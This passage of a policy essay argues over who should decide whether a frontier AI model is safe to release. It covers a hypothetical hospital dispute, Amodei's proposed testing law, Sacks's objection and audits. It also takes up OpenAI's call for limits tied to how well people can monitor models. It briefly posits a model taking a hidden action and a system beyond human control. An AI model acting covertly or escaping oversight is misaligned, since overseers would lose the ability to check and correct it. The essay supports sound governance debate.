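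If managers decide, the chief executive hears them both and can compare the two dangers. He may also think of an option that neither of them suggested, such as paying programmers to repair the old software, and that could well be the best choice. But he is also thinking about the rival's launch date and the share price, and he could easily call one case in 2,000 a pass. The hospitals might then never learn that his head of testing had objected.

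If the people exposed to the risk decide, the company tells the hospitals about the hidden action and the doubts over the tests. Each hospital can then accept or refuse the model for its own systems, but it can't ask every patient or consent for other organizations whose networks the model might reach. A regulator would have to act for them. It might not have enough experts to decide in four weeks, or might refuse simply to avoid blame.

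The head of testing should decide whether the evidence shows that the model is within the limit. If she decides it does not, the chief executive should not be able to overrule her. The chief executive should decide how to use the four weeks, which includes getting the security hole fixed. If he believes that the hole is more dangerous than the model, he can ask the regulator and the hospitals for an exception, but he must show them her objection. The rival's launch date is not a reason for an exception, because it does not make this model safer.

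The company's own staff have probably been using the model for weeks by this time, so the company should require the head of testing to approve it before staff start using it.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

No American regulator can yet settle such a dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would create one or something like it. According to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

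- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test models and could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do at banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
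- A model that passed certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days. He also wanted the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could be stricter in most areas.

Under this plan, technical people outside the company could veto managers' decisions that a frontier model is safe enough. This would avoid some of the problems with vetoes in other industries. NASA's engineers did not know enough about Boeing's thrusters to certify them confidently, whereas evaluators with an employee's access could look at the test records themselves. But if companies choose and pay the licensed testers, the testers could become as dependent on those companies as the employees who checked the 737 MAX were on Boeing.

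The waiting period has the advantage of keeping the model out of the work on its successor without anyone having to object. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, during which its staff can still use a new model for safety and security research. Two weeks may be too short to find much. GPT-4's testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months, a period that a wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered.

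Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security. Amodei called the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's managers can therefore end these steps, as they ended the company's earlier promise to pause.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was using regulation to protect itself from competition. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big laboratories, especially those that sell a single family of models, can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

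The law would cover only companies near the frontier, so most of those businesses would not have to comply. Sacks's argument is stronger for a new company about to catch up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost before it had much income. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the evaluators. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and alter. Exempting these models would leave that concern unaddressed, but covering them would impose the costs Sacks complained about. It would make more sense to base the rules on what a model can do than on the size of its maker.

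Sacks had also objected in September that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic's delay proves him right. But Anthropic can't make its competitors wait, and its customers and neighbors have no say in when it starts again.

### Audits and the burden of proof

Outside testers can judge a model only if the company's own records are reliable. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies set up audit teams that are independent of senior management and report to the board. The auditors would check whether the company's safety procedures worked and would listen to whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledged that there was little direct evidence this would help.

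Internal auditors would be most useful for catching procedural failures, such as when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. They would help less in the hospital dispute, where everyone followed the procedure but disagreed about what the results meant.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that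 the company did not specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

Nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, just as Lund could not prove that the motor would fail. Under a workable rule, the company would have to show that its model is probably within a limit someone else has set, and a reviewer could reject the evidence as too weak.

A law that gives testers the power to block a model also has to say who bears the burden of proof, as the hospital dispute shows. If the regulator could block the model only by showing that it exceeded the limit, the release would go ahead, because the testers had measured half the permitted rate. The regulator could insist on the four extra weeks of tests first if the company had to provide good evidence that the model was within the limit.

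When a model is more capable than any before it, the company should have to show that the model is safe. This would sometimes delay a safe model. But a company usually knows months ahead that it will train a more capable model, so it can start gathering evidence early and avoid part of the delay.
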